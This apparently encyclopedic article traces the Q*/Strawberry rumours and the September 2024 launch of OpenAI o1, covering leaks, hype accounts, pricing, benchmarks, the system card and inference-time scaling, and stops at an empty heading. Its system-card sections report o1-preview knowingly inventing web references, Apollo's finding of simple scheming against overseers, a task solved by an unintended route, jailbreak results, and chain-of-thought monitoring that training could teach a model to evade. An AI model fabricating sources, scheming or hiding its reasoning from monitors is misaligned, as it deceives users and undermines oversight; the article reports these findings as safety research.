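# The Strawberry rumours and the launch of OpenAI o1 in September 2024

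## Leaks and hype accounts before the launch, September 2023 to September 2024

OpenAI o1 is a family of language models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, were released on 12 September 2024. Inside OpenAI, the project had been called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") and later Strawberry. For most of the year before the launch, the public heard about it from journalists with sources in the company and from anonymous accounts on X. Nobody could check whether those accounts had sources.

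A language model is a neural network that people use to answer questions and write. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then adjust it in post-training. One method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and the training pushes it towards whatever earns reward, such as a correct answer. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. In the system card for o1, a safety document published on launch day, OpenAI (2024) said it had used large-scale RL to train the models to reason in a chain of thought. People now usually call such a system a reasoning model.

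Much of the rumour concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but the term roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI defines it as "autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks".

By the summer of 2024, people who followed AI on X had been waiting a long time for something new. On 7 August, VentureBeat noted that nearly 17 months had passed since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had since released GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but not the expected GPT-5, and Anthropic, Google and Meta had caught up on at least some tasks. Romero (2024), in *OpenAI to Launch AI Model That Can Reason in 2 Weeks*, complained that the company had shipped nothing worthwhile since GPT-4, noting that it had shown the video generator Sora without releasing it and that most users still lacked the voice mode Altman had promised.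 Herrman (2024), in *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad*, a column for New York magazine, called the gap between big models a "speculative void", which people filled with clues.

### "Achieved internally"

On 18 September 2023 an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples posted that AGI had been "achieved internally", which readers took to mean at OpenAI. Most of them did not believe it, according to *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, an essay in Romero's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same sentence on r/singularity, a Reddit forum for people who expect machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence. It was his first Reddit comment in seven years, under a post about the Jimmy Apples account going offline, as Cheung (2023) noted in *Sam Altman teases AGI*. He soon added that he was "just memeing" and that OpenAI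 would not announce AGI in a Reddit comment, an edit that DailyAI reproduced, but by then the claim had spread much further than it had from the Jimmy Apples post.

People took Jimmy Apples seriously because followers credited the account with giving GPT-4's release date and mentioning Gobi, the code name of another OpenAI model, months before the technology news site The Information reported on it. The Gobi leak is more impressive because so many people guess release dates that someone will be right, while hardly anyone guesses a code name. On the forum LessWrong, Jorterder (2023), in *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, concluded that the account belonged to a credible insider.

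A commenter under that post was not persuaded. The commenter pointed out that Jimmy Apples deleted his posts every few months, so the evidence for the hits was second-hand, and said some of them looked like a trick familiar from sports fans on Twitter. An account could post eight release dates, one for each of the next eight weeks, and delete the seven wrong ones after a model came out in week five, so that a newcomer would see only the correct prediction. Regular deletion does not prove that anyone did this, but it makes a hit rate impossible to calculate, because admirers keep screenshots of the hits and nobody counts the attempts. The commenter did remember one implausible claim, that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022, five months before OpenAI released GPT-4, with 125 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

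There is even less evidence for 2024. In September of that year, Romero called Jimmy Apples OpenAI's "number one leaker" and took his return to posting as a sign that something was coming. But the coverage from that summer includes no dated post of his about Strawberry, so his accuracy on it can't be judged. The Gobi story makes it plausible that he once heard real gossip, but it doesn't support the much larger claim about AGI, which nothing since has confirmed.

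### Q* and the firing of Altman

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within days. Within the week, Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI. According to a later account in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly preparing to launch new ‘Strawberry’ AI model* (2024), a group of the company's researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of the dangers. Altman had unintentionally fed the story the day before he was fired, when he told an audience that he had been "in the room" in recent weeks while his company pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* quoted the remark the following July.

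The evidence does not establish that Q* led to Altman's firing, although this became a common claim. In September 2024, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s most advanced AI model Strawberry to launch earlier than planned* (2024) listed Q* among the main reasons. The board's public statement cited a lack of candour and did not mention Q*, and the link between Q* and the firing is based on what anonymous people told reporters about a letter. The evidence supports the more modest claim that OpenAI had a reasoning project by late 2023 and that some of its staff were excited or alarmed by it.

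### July 2024: Strawberry in print

The most substantial leak came on 12 July 2024, in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*. Its reporters had seen an internal OpenAI document in May and had a source who knew the project. Strawberry was the new name for Q*. The source said the novelty was a specialised form of post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training, which OpenAI hoped would dramatically improve the model's reasoning. The document described what OpenAI wanted from Strawberry but not how it worked, which the source called a tightly kept secret even inside the company.

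OpenAI wanted models that could plan ahead and carry out "long-horizon tasks", which require a series of actions over an extended period. The models would browse the web on their own and do what OpenAI called "deep research", with help from a "computer-using agent" that could act on its findings. OpenAI was building a dataset for this purpose, but Reuters could not establish what it contained. The company also planned to test the models on the work of software and machine-learning engineers. Two other people described demonstrations in which Q* answered science and maths questions beyond the commercial models of the day. OpenAI's spokesperson replied with a general statement about research into reasoning and did not address Strawberry.

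One source also compared Strawberry to STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", a 2022 method from Stanford. A model writes out its reasoning for problems whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers train the model on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeat the cycle with the improved model. This way, the model produces its own training data. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, told Reuters that in theory the method could take language models beyond human-level intelligence, which he found "both exciting and terrifying". People on X shared this as a remark about Strawberry, but Goodman had no connection with OpenAI and knew nothing about the project.

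That same week Bloomberg published a scale on which OpenAI had begun to measure its own progress towards AGI. Axios listed the five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

Company leaders had told staff that OpenAI's systems were at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. Axios asked whether the company was just replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" is about as hard to define as AGI. The complaint was fair, but people on X still began using "level 2" to signal that they were in the know.

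### August 2024: strawberries everywhere

On 7 August Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in planters, captioned "i love summer in the garden". One user replied "STRAWBERRY SUMMER RELEASE CONFIRMED" in a thread that Business Insider wrote up. TechRadar's *Everyone thinks this picture of strawberries is teasing a major ChatGPT update* suggested that an update was on its way but advised readers not to expect it soon. A week later the photograph had 6.5 million views, according to the newsletter ArtSmart.

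People also speculated about the code name. A popular joke that August was to ask a chatbot how many r's there are in "strawberry". Models often got it wrong, partly because they read tokens and not letters, and Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) raised the possibility that OpenAI's project would add the ability to count. The day after the launch, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote, "We just chose a random word", in a post that Willison (2024) preserved. Brown said the match with the joke was a coincidence as far as anyone there knew.

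Altman's followers thought they had found a better clue in the Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put one question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Developers sometimes test unreleased models there under false names. A model called "anonymous-chatbot" had just appeared, and early users said it reasoned better than GPT-4o. Some decided that it was Q*. The AI Pulse's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Teases "Strawberry"* listed a second mystery model, "sus-column-r". In mid-August, anonymous-chatbot was revealed to be an updated GPT-4o, and sus-column-r an early version of Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Outside testers had been using early versions of Strawberry since the beginning of the month, but neither Arena model was one of them.

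The leading hype account of the summer was iruletheworldmo, an anonymous X account with strawberry emojis in its display name and a still from the film *Her* as its picture. "[Y]ou're about to taste agi", it wrote in early August, and it claimed that the singularity had arrived and that the evolution would begin that night. Hours after the garden photograph, it posted something about "level 2", and Altman replied. The exchange survives mainly as screenshots. His reply seems to have been "amazing tbh", the label on an image in a blog post by Marie Haynes, a search-marketing specialist who followed the account closely. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Departures and the “Strawberry” Mystery* recorded theories that an OpenAI insider ran the account, or that an AI did, and the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, leaned towards the AI. The same article noted some evidence against the idea that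 AGI was close. Two of OpenAI's co-founders and a product leader had just left or gone on leave, and one observer asked why prominent people would walk out of a company on the verge of AGI.

The account announced GPT-5 for 15 August, but the model did not appear. Instead, some listeners in X's live audio rooms, called Spaces, mistook a human speaker for GPT-5. They noticed her fluent answers and her manner of speaking, and they tested her as they would a chatbot, by asking for numbered lists. One Reddit user wrote that he thought he had just heard a live demonstration. When OpenAI researchers put their names to a paper on proving who is a real person online, believers took that as another clue. The speaker released a video mocking the speculation, and some people treated the video as further proof that she was a machine.

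Herrman reported that even Pliny the Liberator, an account well known for breaking AI models' safeguards, was taken in for a while and had to hold a debriefing for angry followers. r/singularity banned any mention of iruletheworldmo, and some OpenAI employees posted appeals for calm. On 17 August Haynes added a note to her own blog post saying that she had fallen for a grift that had made her question her sanity. Ten days later Business Insider's *The Sam Altman stans are having a meltdown. This sounds familiar* (2024) called the account's pose as an insider "totally untrue" and compared the scene to pop fandom, where people build elaborate lore from tiny signs. By 28 August the rumours had drawn enough attention that McCullough (2024) opened an episode of the technology podcast *Techmeme Ride Home* by explaining the strawberries to listeners who had not followed them.

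### Was Altman in on it?

The photograph was surely deliberate. The Information wrote that it "almost certainly" referred to the project, and guessed that Altman felt free to joke about the name because it was already public. Reuters had printed it less than four weeks before, so the photograph was a joke that gave nothing away, though it may also have been marketing. OpenAI was looking for money that summer, and The Information reported that by 23 September Altman seemed to have investors lined up for more than $6 billion. Herrman argued that the company's cryptic posts and grand claims built anticipation "in ways that materially benefit OpenAI". They did, but nobody has produced a plan or a source inside the company to show that OpenAI intended this.

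Altman's reply to iruletheworldmo is harder to excuse. The garden picture could mislead only people who wanted to be misled, but a friendly reply from the head of OpenAI gave credibility to a pretend insider. Haynes asked at the time how Altman could be comfortable with this if the account was a troll. After what his Reddit comment had set off in September 2023, Altman could not claim to be unaware of his reach. Most likely, he enjoyed the joke, didn't mind what it did for his company and gave little thought to the people who would believe it. He could try to calm speculation when he wanted to. In August 2024 the appeals for calm came from his staff, but in January 2025, when X filled with rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he told people himself to lower their expectations, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

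### What the reporters had

On 27 August The Information, citing two people involved in the work, reported that OpenAI's researchers aimed to launch Strawberry inside a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, as soon as that autumn. The model could solve maths problems it had not seen before, which chatbots could not then do reliably, and had been trained in programming. OpenAI employees had also shown colleagues that it could solve Connections, a word puzzle in the *New York Times*. SiliconANGLE added an older claim that it scored above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems on which GPT-4o scored 76.6%.

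A companion piece in The Information also reported that OpenAI had demonstrated the technology to American national security officials that summer and was using Strawberry to help develop Orion, its next flagship language model. Strawberry would write out correct solutions to hard problems and OpenAI would train Orion on them, which might reduce Orion's errors and ease the shortage of good human text. ChatGPT's users would get a distillation, a smaller and cheaper model trained to imitate the large one.

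On 10 September, The Information reported that the model would be released within two weeks, earlier than previously expected, according to two people who had tried it. Singh (2024) relayed the report for Reuters in *OpenAI plans to release 'Strawberry' for ChatGPT in two weeks, Information reports*, writing that the first version would handle only text and would "think" before responding. SiliconANGLE reported that the model typically took 10 to 20 seconds to answer and sometimes spent too long on simple questions, and that some testers doubted the answers were worth the wait.

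On the morning of 12 September, The Information reported that OpenAI would release the model before the end of the week, including a version for free ChatGPT users. OpenAI released it that day to paying users, without web browsing or file uploads (Fortune, 2024).

| Kind of source | Date | Claim | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 12 July 2024 | OpenAI has a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly Q*, which relies on post-training | Reuters | Right |
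| Press | 12 July 2024 | OpenAI wants it to browse the web and do "deep research" | Reuters | Not at launch; OpenAI released a research agent of that name in February 2025 |
| Press | 27 August 2024 | Launch in a chatbot as soon as autumn | The Information | Right, and slightly too late |
| Press | 27 August 2024 | Strawberry is helping to develop Orion | The Information | Orion came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025; Strawberry's part in it is unconfirmed |
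| Press | 10 September 2024 | Launch within two weeks | The Information | Right; it took two days |
| Press | 12 September 2024 | A version for free users that week | The Information | Wrong |
| Anonymous | 18 September 2023 | AGI "achieved internally" | Jimmy Apples, via The Algorithmic Bridge | No evidence for it |
| Anonymous | Early August 2024 | AGI and the singularity are here | iruletheworldmo, via Herrman | Wrong |
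| Anonymous | August 2024 | GPT-5 on 15 August | iruletheworldmo, via Haynes | Wrong; GPT-5 came a year later |

The comparison is a little unfair to the anonymous accounts, because the press remembered their most extravagant posts and may have forgotten duller ones that came true. Still, the reporters' weakest claims were about plans, which companies change, while the hype accounts predicted events that would have changed the world overnight. The web research arrived five months late, and the free version was also delayed. Orion's release date was a similar case. An October report said Orion would come out by December, and OpenAI denied it, as Mindplex's *OpenAI denies rumors but confirms plans for new AI technology* (2024) recorded. On 12 September, someone who had read only the press would have expected a slow, text-only model that was especially good at maths and code.

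## The launch of o1 on 12 September 2024

OpenAI released two models that Thursday and showed charts of a third model's scores. o1-preview was an early version of its new reasoning model, and o1-mini was a smaller, faster and cheaper model that did best at code. The third was o1, which *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024) called "the next model update". Most of the scores people repeated that week were for o1, although the public could not use it until 5 December.

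Altman, whose jokes had fed the summer's rumours, played down the launch. Futurism's *A Copy Editor's Worst Nightmare* reports that he called o1 "still flawed, still limited" and said it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. When asked whether it was AGI, he said no.

### What people could use

ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers got both models on launch day and had to select them manually from a menu. They could send 30 messages a week to o1-preview and 50 to o1-mini. Five days later, OpenAI raised the limits to 50 a week for o1-preview and 50 a day for o1-mini. Companies and universities with their own ChatGPT plans had to wait until the week after launch. OpenAI promised free users access to o1-mini but gave no date. *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) reported that, according to Noam Brown, OpenAI was releasing a preview partly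 to see how people used it and where it needed work.

Developers could build on the models through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other software call a model, but only if they had already spent at least $1,000 on it. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison (2024) reported this condition from the documentation, along with a list of missing features that included image inputs and the use of outside tools.

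OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page lists a price of $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 at the time, and o1-mini $3 and $12, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. Those prices understate the difference, because OpenAI billed the hidden chain of thought as output. The company suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens of reasoning for a suitable prompt. Using all of them would cost $1.50 before the answer began, while GPT-4o could write a 500-token answer for less than a cent.

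When a user asked a question in ChatGPT, short notes on the model's progress appeared before the answer. In a demonstration for The Verge, the model took 30 seconds on a puzzle about the ages of a prince and a princess, and OpenAI warned developers that some requests could take several minutes.

Willison collected examples of what the model could do with the extra time. One user asked how many words there would be in its reply. After ten seconds and five visible steps, it correctly answered, "There are seven words in this sentence." Ethan Mollick, who had been trying the models for a few weeks, gave o1-preview a crossword. In its notes, the model found that the first letters of two crossing entries did not match and considered "CONS" in place of "LIES", a kind of revision that a model can't make if it writes its answer immediately.

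### The hidden chain of thought

Those notes were only a summary that a model had written for the user. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why the company hid the raw chain of thought. The main reason was monitoring. If the chain faithfully records how the model reaches its answer, OpenAI can search it for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating a user. OpenAI said that for this to work, it could not train the chain to follow its policies or please users. A model trained that way might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. But a chain without such training may contain things that a company doesn't want its customers to read, so OpenAI hid it. It also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage" without explaining either. Willison took the second to mean that rivals could train their own models on the chains.

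Readers interested in AI safety were divided. Some were pleased that OpenAI was not training the chain of thought to look good, since this gave the model less incentive to hide anything there. Others suspected that the talk of monitoring was mostly meant to hide the commercial motive. Several also noticed that OpenAI seemed to contradict itself. It said that it had improved safety by integrating its policies into the chain of thought, but a few paragraphs later it said that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain. OpenAI did not explain how both could be true, and these readers' best guess was that it had taught the model the rules and how to reason about them, but had not rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in the chain.

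The smokescreen charge is partly right. OpenAI can read the chains whether or not its customers can, so monitoring alone doesn't require secrecy. The safety case for secrecy is indirect, since it rests on the pressure OpenAI would face to clean up the chains if everyone could see them. The commercial case is more direct, and OpenAI admitted to it. Willison, who had to pay for tokens he could not inspect, called the decision "a big step backwards".

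Some early evidence suggested that monitoring could work. OpenAI had GPT-4o look for deception in o1-preview's chains of thought and answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts, and it flagged 0.8% of them. In about half of those, the chain contained signs that the model knew its answer was wrong. In one example, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it could not look up web addresses and should give plausible ones, and its answer listed pages that did not exist. From the answer alone, this would have looked like an honest mistake. The 0.8% is a rough figure, because the monitor had been right 92% of the time on a small test set. OpenAI acknowledged that it was an open research question whether a chain of thought accurately reflects what a model is doing.

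### The scores

OpenAI compared the models mainly on three tests. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-question exam for strong high-school students. GPQA Diamond is a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions meant to require graduate-level knowledge. Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and gives competitors chess-style ratings. OpenAI simulated these contests, allowing ten submissions per problem. For AIME and GPQA Diamond, the table shows how often each model answered correctly in a single attempt.

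| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 (unreleased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

The launch announcement reported 83% on the maths exam and the 89th percentile in programming. Both figures were for o1, and the 83% also depended on a vote among 64 attempts at each question. Subscribers got o1-preview, which was a good deal weaker. It achieved most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o in science but only about half in maths and programming. OpenAI labelled the models in its charts, so it didn't hide the difference, but anyone who read only the announcement before opening ChatGPT would have expected too much.

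The claim that o1 had reached the level of a PhD came from its score on the GPQA Diamond benchmark. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer the questions, and o1 scored higher than they did. OpenAI warned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve.

A leak before the launch had claimed a score of more than 90% on the MATH problems. This was right for o1, which got 94.8%, but not for o1-preview, which got 85.5%. Another leak, about the word puzzle Connections, was better supported. In an early outside test on 436 of the puzzles, o1-preview scored 87.1, o1-mini 42.2 and GPT-4o 26.5.

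This kind of model does well on exams with one right answer, but its advantage was smaller elsewhere. OpenAI showed people pairs of unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o and asked which they preferred. They chose o1-preview by a large margin for maths, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some writing tasks. On about 4,000 short factual questions, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 44% for o1-preview and 61% for GPT-4o. But testers had told the company that the new models seemed to make things up more often, and that o1-preview's detailed answers made it more convincing.

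Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher who had helped build o1, wrote that it was not easy to find prompts where GPT-4o failed, o1 succeeded and he could grade the answer. When he did find one, he wrote, o1 felt "totally magical". Willison, who quoted him, expected to keep using GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most things.

### The system card

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. In 2024 the framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). Each category was rated low, medium, high or critical, and the highest rating became the overall rating. OpenAI could release a model rated medium or below.

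o1-preview and o1-mini were medium overall. Firstpost described this as the highest risk level OpenAI had ever given its technology, which is true only in the sense that it tied the record. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) had rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion a month earlier, which OpenAI counted as medium overall. The new part was the medium rating for CBRN, a first that Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, picked out correctly.

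The reason was that OpenAI found the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It asked 44 biology experts to compare the models' answers to questions about such threats with answers by other experts. They judged the answers from a version of o1-preview without its final safety training more accurate than the experts' answers 72% of the time, compared with about 51% for GPT-4o. Six experts who used the model for a week all said that it sped up their searches.

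OpenAI said that the models did not enable non-experts to create such a threat, because that takes hands-on laboratory skill. This was the weaker half of its case, because it rested on an argument about laboratory work rather than a trial with novices. One of OpenAI's outside assessments also described the model's laboratory protocols as thorough enough for novices to follow. OpenAI had not shown that its claim was right, though it may well have been, since a good protocol doesn't give a novice manual skill.

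The results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, were better. On StrongREJECT, a test that counts only the most effective tenth of known techniques for each prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.22 for safety and o1-preview 0.84. But human testers had written most of their own jailbreaks against earlier versions, and OpenAI then reran them on o1-preview. Reused jailbreaks are easier to resist than ones written against the model being tested. Most automated attacks still succeeded, with o1-preview resisting 44% of them and o1-mini 15%.

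METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI systems could become catastrophically dangerous, tested the models as agents, which carry out a task on a computer in a series of steps. It had access to an early version from 26 August, but to o1-preview itself only from 3 to 9 September. The agents did no better than those built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They drew up sensible plans and wrote good code in one go, but struggled to use tools and to respond when something went wrong. When METR changed the setup so that o1-preview advised other models, the results caught up with those of the Claude agents.

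METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the models' abilities because their performance was so sensitive to the setup. A little work on the software around them had produced large gains, and most of the remaining failures looked fixable. Six days of testing was enough to demonstrate some of o1-preview's abilities but too short to rule out others, which is what a safety test most needs to do.

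Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, concluded that o1-preview was capable of simple scheming, meaning it could game its overseers to pursue a goal, but probably not of scheming that led to catastrophe. In one security test, a fault had made the task impossible to solve as intended, but a version of the model got the answer another way. OpenAI considered this behaviour benign but also said it showed elements of "power seeking".

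These findings quickly became part of the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the makers of the most expensive models to reduce the risk of their use in catastrophes such as a biological attack. The legislature had passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign it. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk* reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, had pointed to the urgency of such legislation in coverage of the new rating.

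By 22 September, Bengio was also using Apollo's results to make his case. He told Business Insider, for *AI 'godfather' says OpenAI's new model may be able to deceive* (2024), that o1 needed "much stronger safety tests" and that regulatory oversight was necessary "right now". In that article, OpenAI cited the same medium rating as a sign that o1-preview was safe to release. Both uses of the rating were legitimate. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated medium, and Bengio wanted oversight because scientists did not yet know how to be confident that AI would "behave as intended".

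Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public "a false sense of security". His objection did not depend on o1.

### First verdicts

The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, gave the most quoted verdict after trying a prototype on three tasks. The first was a vaguely worded question that could be answered by finding the right theorem in the literature. An earlier GPT model had mentioned some relevant ideas but invented the details. The prototype identified Cramér's theorem and gave a perfectly satisfactory answer.

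The second was a hard problem in complex analysis. The model reached a correct and well-written solution, but only with a lot of hints. It did not produce the key ideas itself, and it made some serious mistakes. In a post that Willison preserved, Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". He added that earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent student.

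For the third, he asked the model to begin translating a proof about prime numbers into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. It broke the problem into sensible pieces, but its code contained errors, partly because it had learned too little about recent versions of Lean.

People often repeated Tao's comparison of o1 to a graduate student as a general assessment of the model, but it described only the second task, and he was more impressed by o1's work on the first. He guessed that after one or two more rounds of improvement the tool might match a competent graduate student and could then be of real use in research, and later models went well past that level.

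Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, had a more systematic basis for comparison. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had tested GPT-4, with tools for calculation and programming, on 105 high-school and college-level problems they had written themselves. He found that o1-preview was a significant improvement but still "considerably short of perfect", and that it often failed problems that required visualising objects in space. The problems Davis and Aaronson wrote were less likely to be in the model's training data than questions from a published exam.

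Tests of planning and abstraction gave sceptics further evidence. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati ran o1-preview on PlanBench, whose problems include finding the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks. The model solved nearly all the ordinary block problems, but only about a quarter of those that needed long plans. It solved about half when the researchers replaced the familiar words with real but unrelated ones, and about 37% when they used random strings of letters. A system that had fully grasped the rules would have done equally well whatever words were used. Earlier language models, however, had solved hardly any of the disguised problems.

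ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on visual puzzles that are easy for most people, found that o1-preview scored 21% on its public set, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet but taking far longer. This result was outdated sooner than the others. In December 2024, a preview of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, scored above 75% on the puzzles.

### The full o1 in December

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with a new system card that contained some odd results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software, OpenAI reported 40.9% for o1 and 41.3% for o1-preview. The finished model seemed no better than the preview on this test, and it looked worse on some others.

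An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, which was worse at following instructions. He said the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way, and that he was "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better".

The explanation reassured people who wanted a good model, but it alarmed those who wanted the released version to have been tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, pointed out that the card was supposed to establish whether o1 was safe to release. If the version OpenAI had tested was substantially weaker, its scores gave only a lower bound on o1's abilities, and a safety decision needs an upper bound. He expected that o1 was still rated correctly, or at worst one step too low in a category or two, but thought the same mistake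 with a stronger model could be disastrous. He sent OpenAI his questions and a draft, and two days later had no substantive reply. The outside evaluations had a similar gap. METR's staff later confirmed that they too had worked on an earlier checkpoint, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, wrote that they had tested "a version of" o1.

OpenAI ran its risk tests on a nearly finished version of o1-preview, which scored 28.4% on SWE-bench Verified, below GPT-4o. The final version scored 41.4%. OpenAI published both scores in the September system card and said that the difference did not change the risk rating.

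## Inference-time compute as a second way to scale

OpenAI's research post on launch day included two charts showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME maths exam rose with the amount of RL training and with inference-time compute. Inference-time compute, which many sources call test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Before o1, AI companies had improved language models mainly by spending more on pre-training. The inference chart suggested that they could also improve a trained model's answers by using more compute per question.

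### The two charts

Both charts measure compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed amount. The points lie roughly on a straight line, so over the middle range

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(compute)

Here a sets the starting level, and b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but a later version gave relative values. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, analysed these in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). With 100 times as much inference-time compute, o1's score rose from about 20% to about 80%, so b was about 30. With 100 times as much RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, so b was about half as large. Doubling inference-time compute therefore added about nine points, and doubling RL compute added about five.

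The formula has to fail at both ends, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. If it held beyond 80%, another tenfold increase in thinking would take o1 to 110%. The full curve is S-shaped, and the straight line fits its middle. Near 0%, a little more compute changes almost nothing because the model still can't finish even the easier problems. Only the hardest problems are left near 100%.

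Pre-training also needs huge increases in compute for each improvement. Ord estimates that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. But a company can spread the cost of pre-training over every question users ask, while it pays for inference again with each question. Inference is more flexible, though, because a user can spend more on one hard problem without waiting for a new model or making easy questions more expensive.

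Noam Brown wrote in a launch-day thread that "we're no longer bottlenecked by pretraining", a line quoted in *Beware of the new scaling paradigm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. o1 thought for seconds, but OpenAI wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks". People had been worrying that AI progress would stall because pre-training was becoming so expensive and might run out of data. Brown responded to that worry on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, saying that o1-preview mattered more for what it meant for the future than for what it could do.

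Brown was right about the thinking time. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), his slides for a Stanford course, he wrote that o3 worked for minutes, that a later model which won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and that software built around models now keeps them working for days or weeks. But "no longer bottlenecked" was too strong, because extra thinking needs a good pre-trained model. According to the notes to his June 2025 interview in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the gains from reasoning could only have come after GPT-4. Pre-training still mattered, though it was no longer the only way to improve models.

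Brown also argued that inference compute had a lot of room to grow. A typical chatbot query cost about a cent, and people would pay a million dollars to solve some problems, which is a factor of 100 million, or eight orders of magnitude. This estimates how much people might spend, but it doesn't show that accuracy would keep rising with spending. o1 gained most of the available score on AIME within two orders of magnitude, so the other six are only useful for much harder problems. In his 2026 slides, Brown used the same arithmetic to raise a concern about safety testing. Companies typically test models for dangerous abilities on budgets below $100, while a hostile state could easily spend $10 million. He wants safety tests to project how a model's abilities would grow with that much spending.

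### Many attempts or one long chain

OpenAI also reported what happened when o1 tried each AIME problem many times.

| Attempts per problem | How OpenAI chose the answer | Accuracy | Problems solved out of 15 | Gain per tenfold increase in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No choice needed | 74% | 11.1 | |
| 64 | Most common answer | 83% | 12.5 | About 5 points |
| 1,000 | A learned scorer's favourite | 93% | 13.9 | About 6 points |

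The last column divides the gain over a single attempt by the number of tenfold increases in attempts (1.8 for 64 attempts and 3 for 1,000). These gains are far below the 30 points in the inference chart, partly because o1 was already at 74%, where the S-curve flattens.

The other reason is that this is parallel sampling, which differs from letting the model write one longer chain of thought. In a long chain, the model can build on what it has already written and go back to fix mistakes. Parallel attempts each start from scratch, so the 64th can't use anything from the first. They run at the same time, so the user doesn't wait longer, but Brown notes that they use compute less efficiently and that voting stops helping before 100 attempts. If the model's most common answer is wrong, more votes won't correct it. A scorer can still select a correct answer that appears rarely, provided it gives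 that answer the highest score.

OpenAI showed even more clearly how much depends on recognising the right answer when it trained a version of o1 for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points. OpenAI estimated that picking submissions at random would have scored only 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without needing to choose among its programs.

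### Earlier work

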